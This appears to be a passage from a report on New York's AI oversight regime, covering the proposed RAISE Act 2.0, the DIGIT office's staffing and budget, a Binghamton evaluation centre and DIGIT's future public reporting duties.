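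Other critics want the state to do more. StateScoop's *New York’s RAISE Act 2.0 would expand AI oversight* (2026) describes a proposed second version that would require audits by state-licensed auditors, give regulators more authority over how companies develop models, and possibly limit the companies' computing power. *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces* (Spangler, 2026) reports that the governor said in September that New York might require a "kill switch". Both ideas surfaced before the portal had opened, so neither grew out of the filings, though their early appearance may worry people who fear that registration leads to tighter control.

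Hochul announced DIGIT in January 2026, and its first full-time employee, Marc Gilman, was appointed in September, with more staff to follow, according to WRFA's *AI Developers Required To Register With NYS, Follow Strict Guidelines*. Its reported budget is about the same as CAISI's appropriation for 2026, although CAISI has to test models and DIGIT does not. On 17 November Attorney General Letitia James announced a separate unit to enforce the law and was still hiring for it.

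On the day the portal opened, Hochul launched a research centre at Binghamton University that will evaluate AI systems and help DIGIT review developers' frameworks. Engadget's *New York will independently test AI models* notes that the centre can study only what companies disclose publicly. DIGIT will receive confidential summaries about unreleased models, but the centre's scientists will have no right to test those models to check whether the summaries are true.

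DIGIT must publish the list of companies that have filed, so outsiders will be able to see which developers are missing. Its annual reports, the first due in 2028, must combine the incident reports so that no company can be identified. They may also recommend changes to the law, which would be an obvious opportunity to ask for the names of the models.
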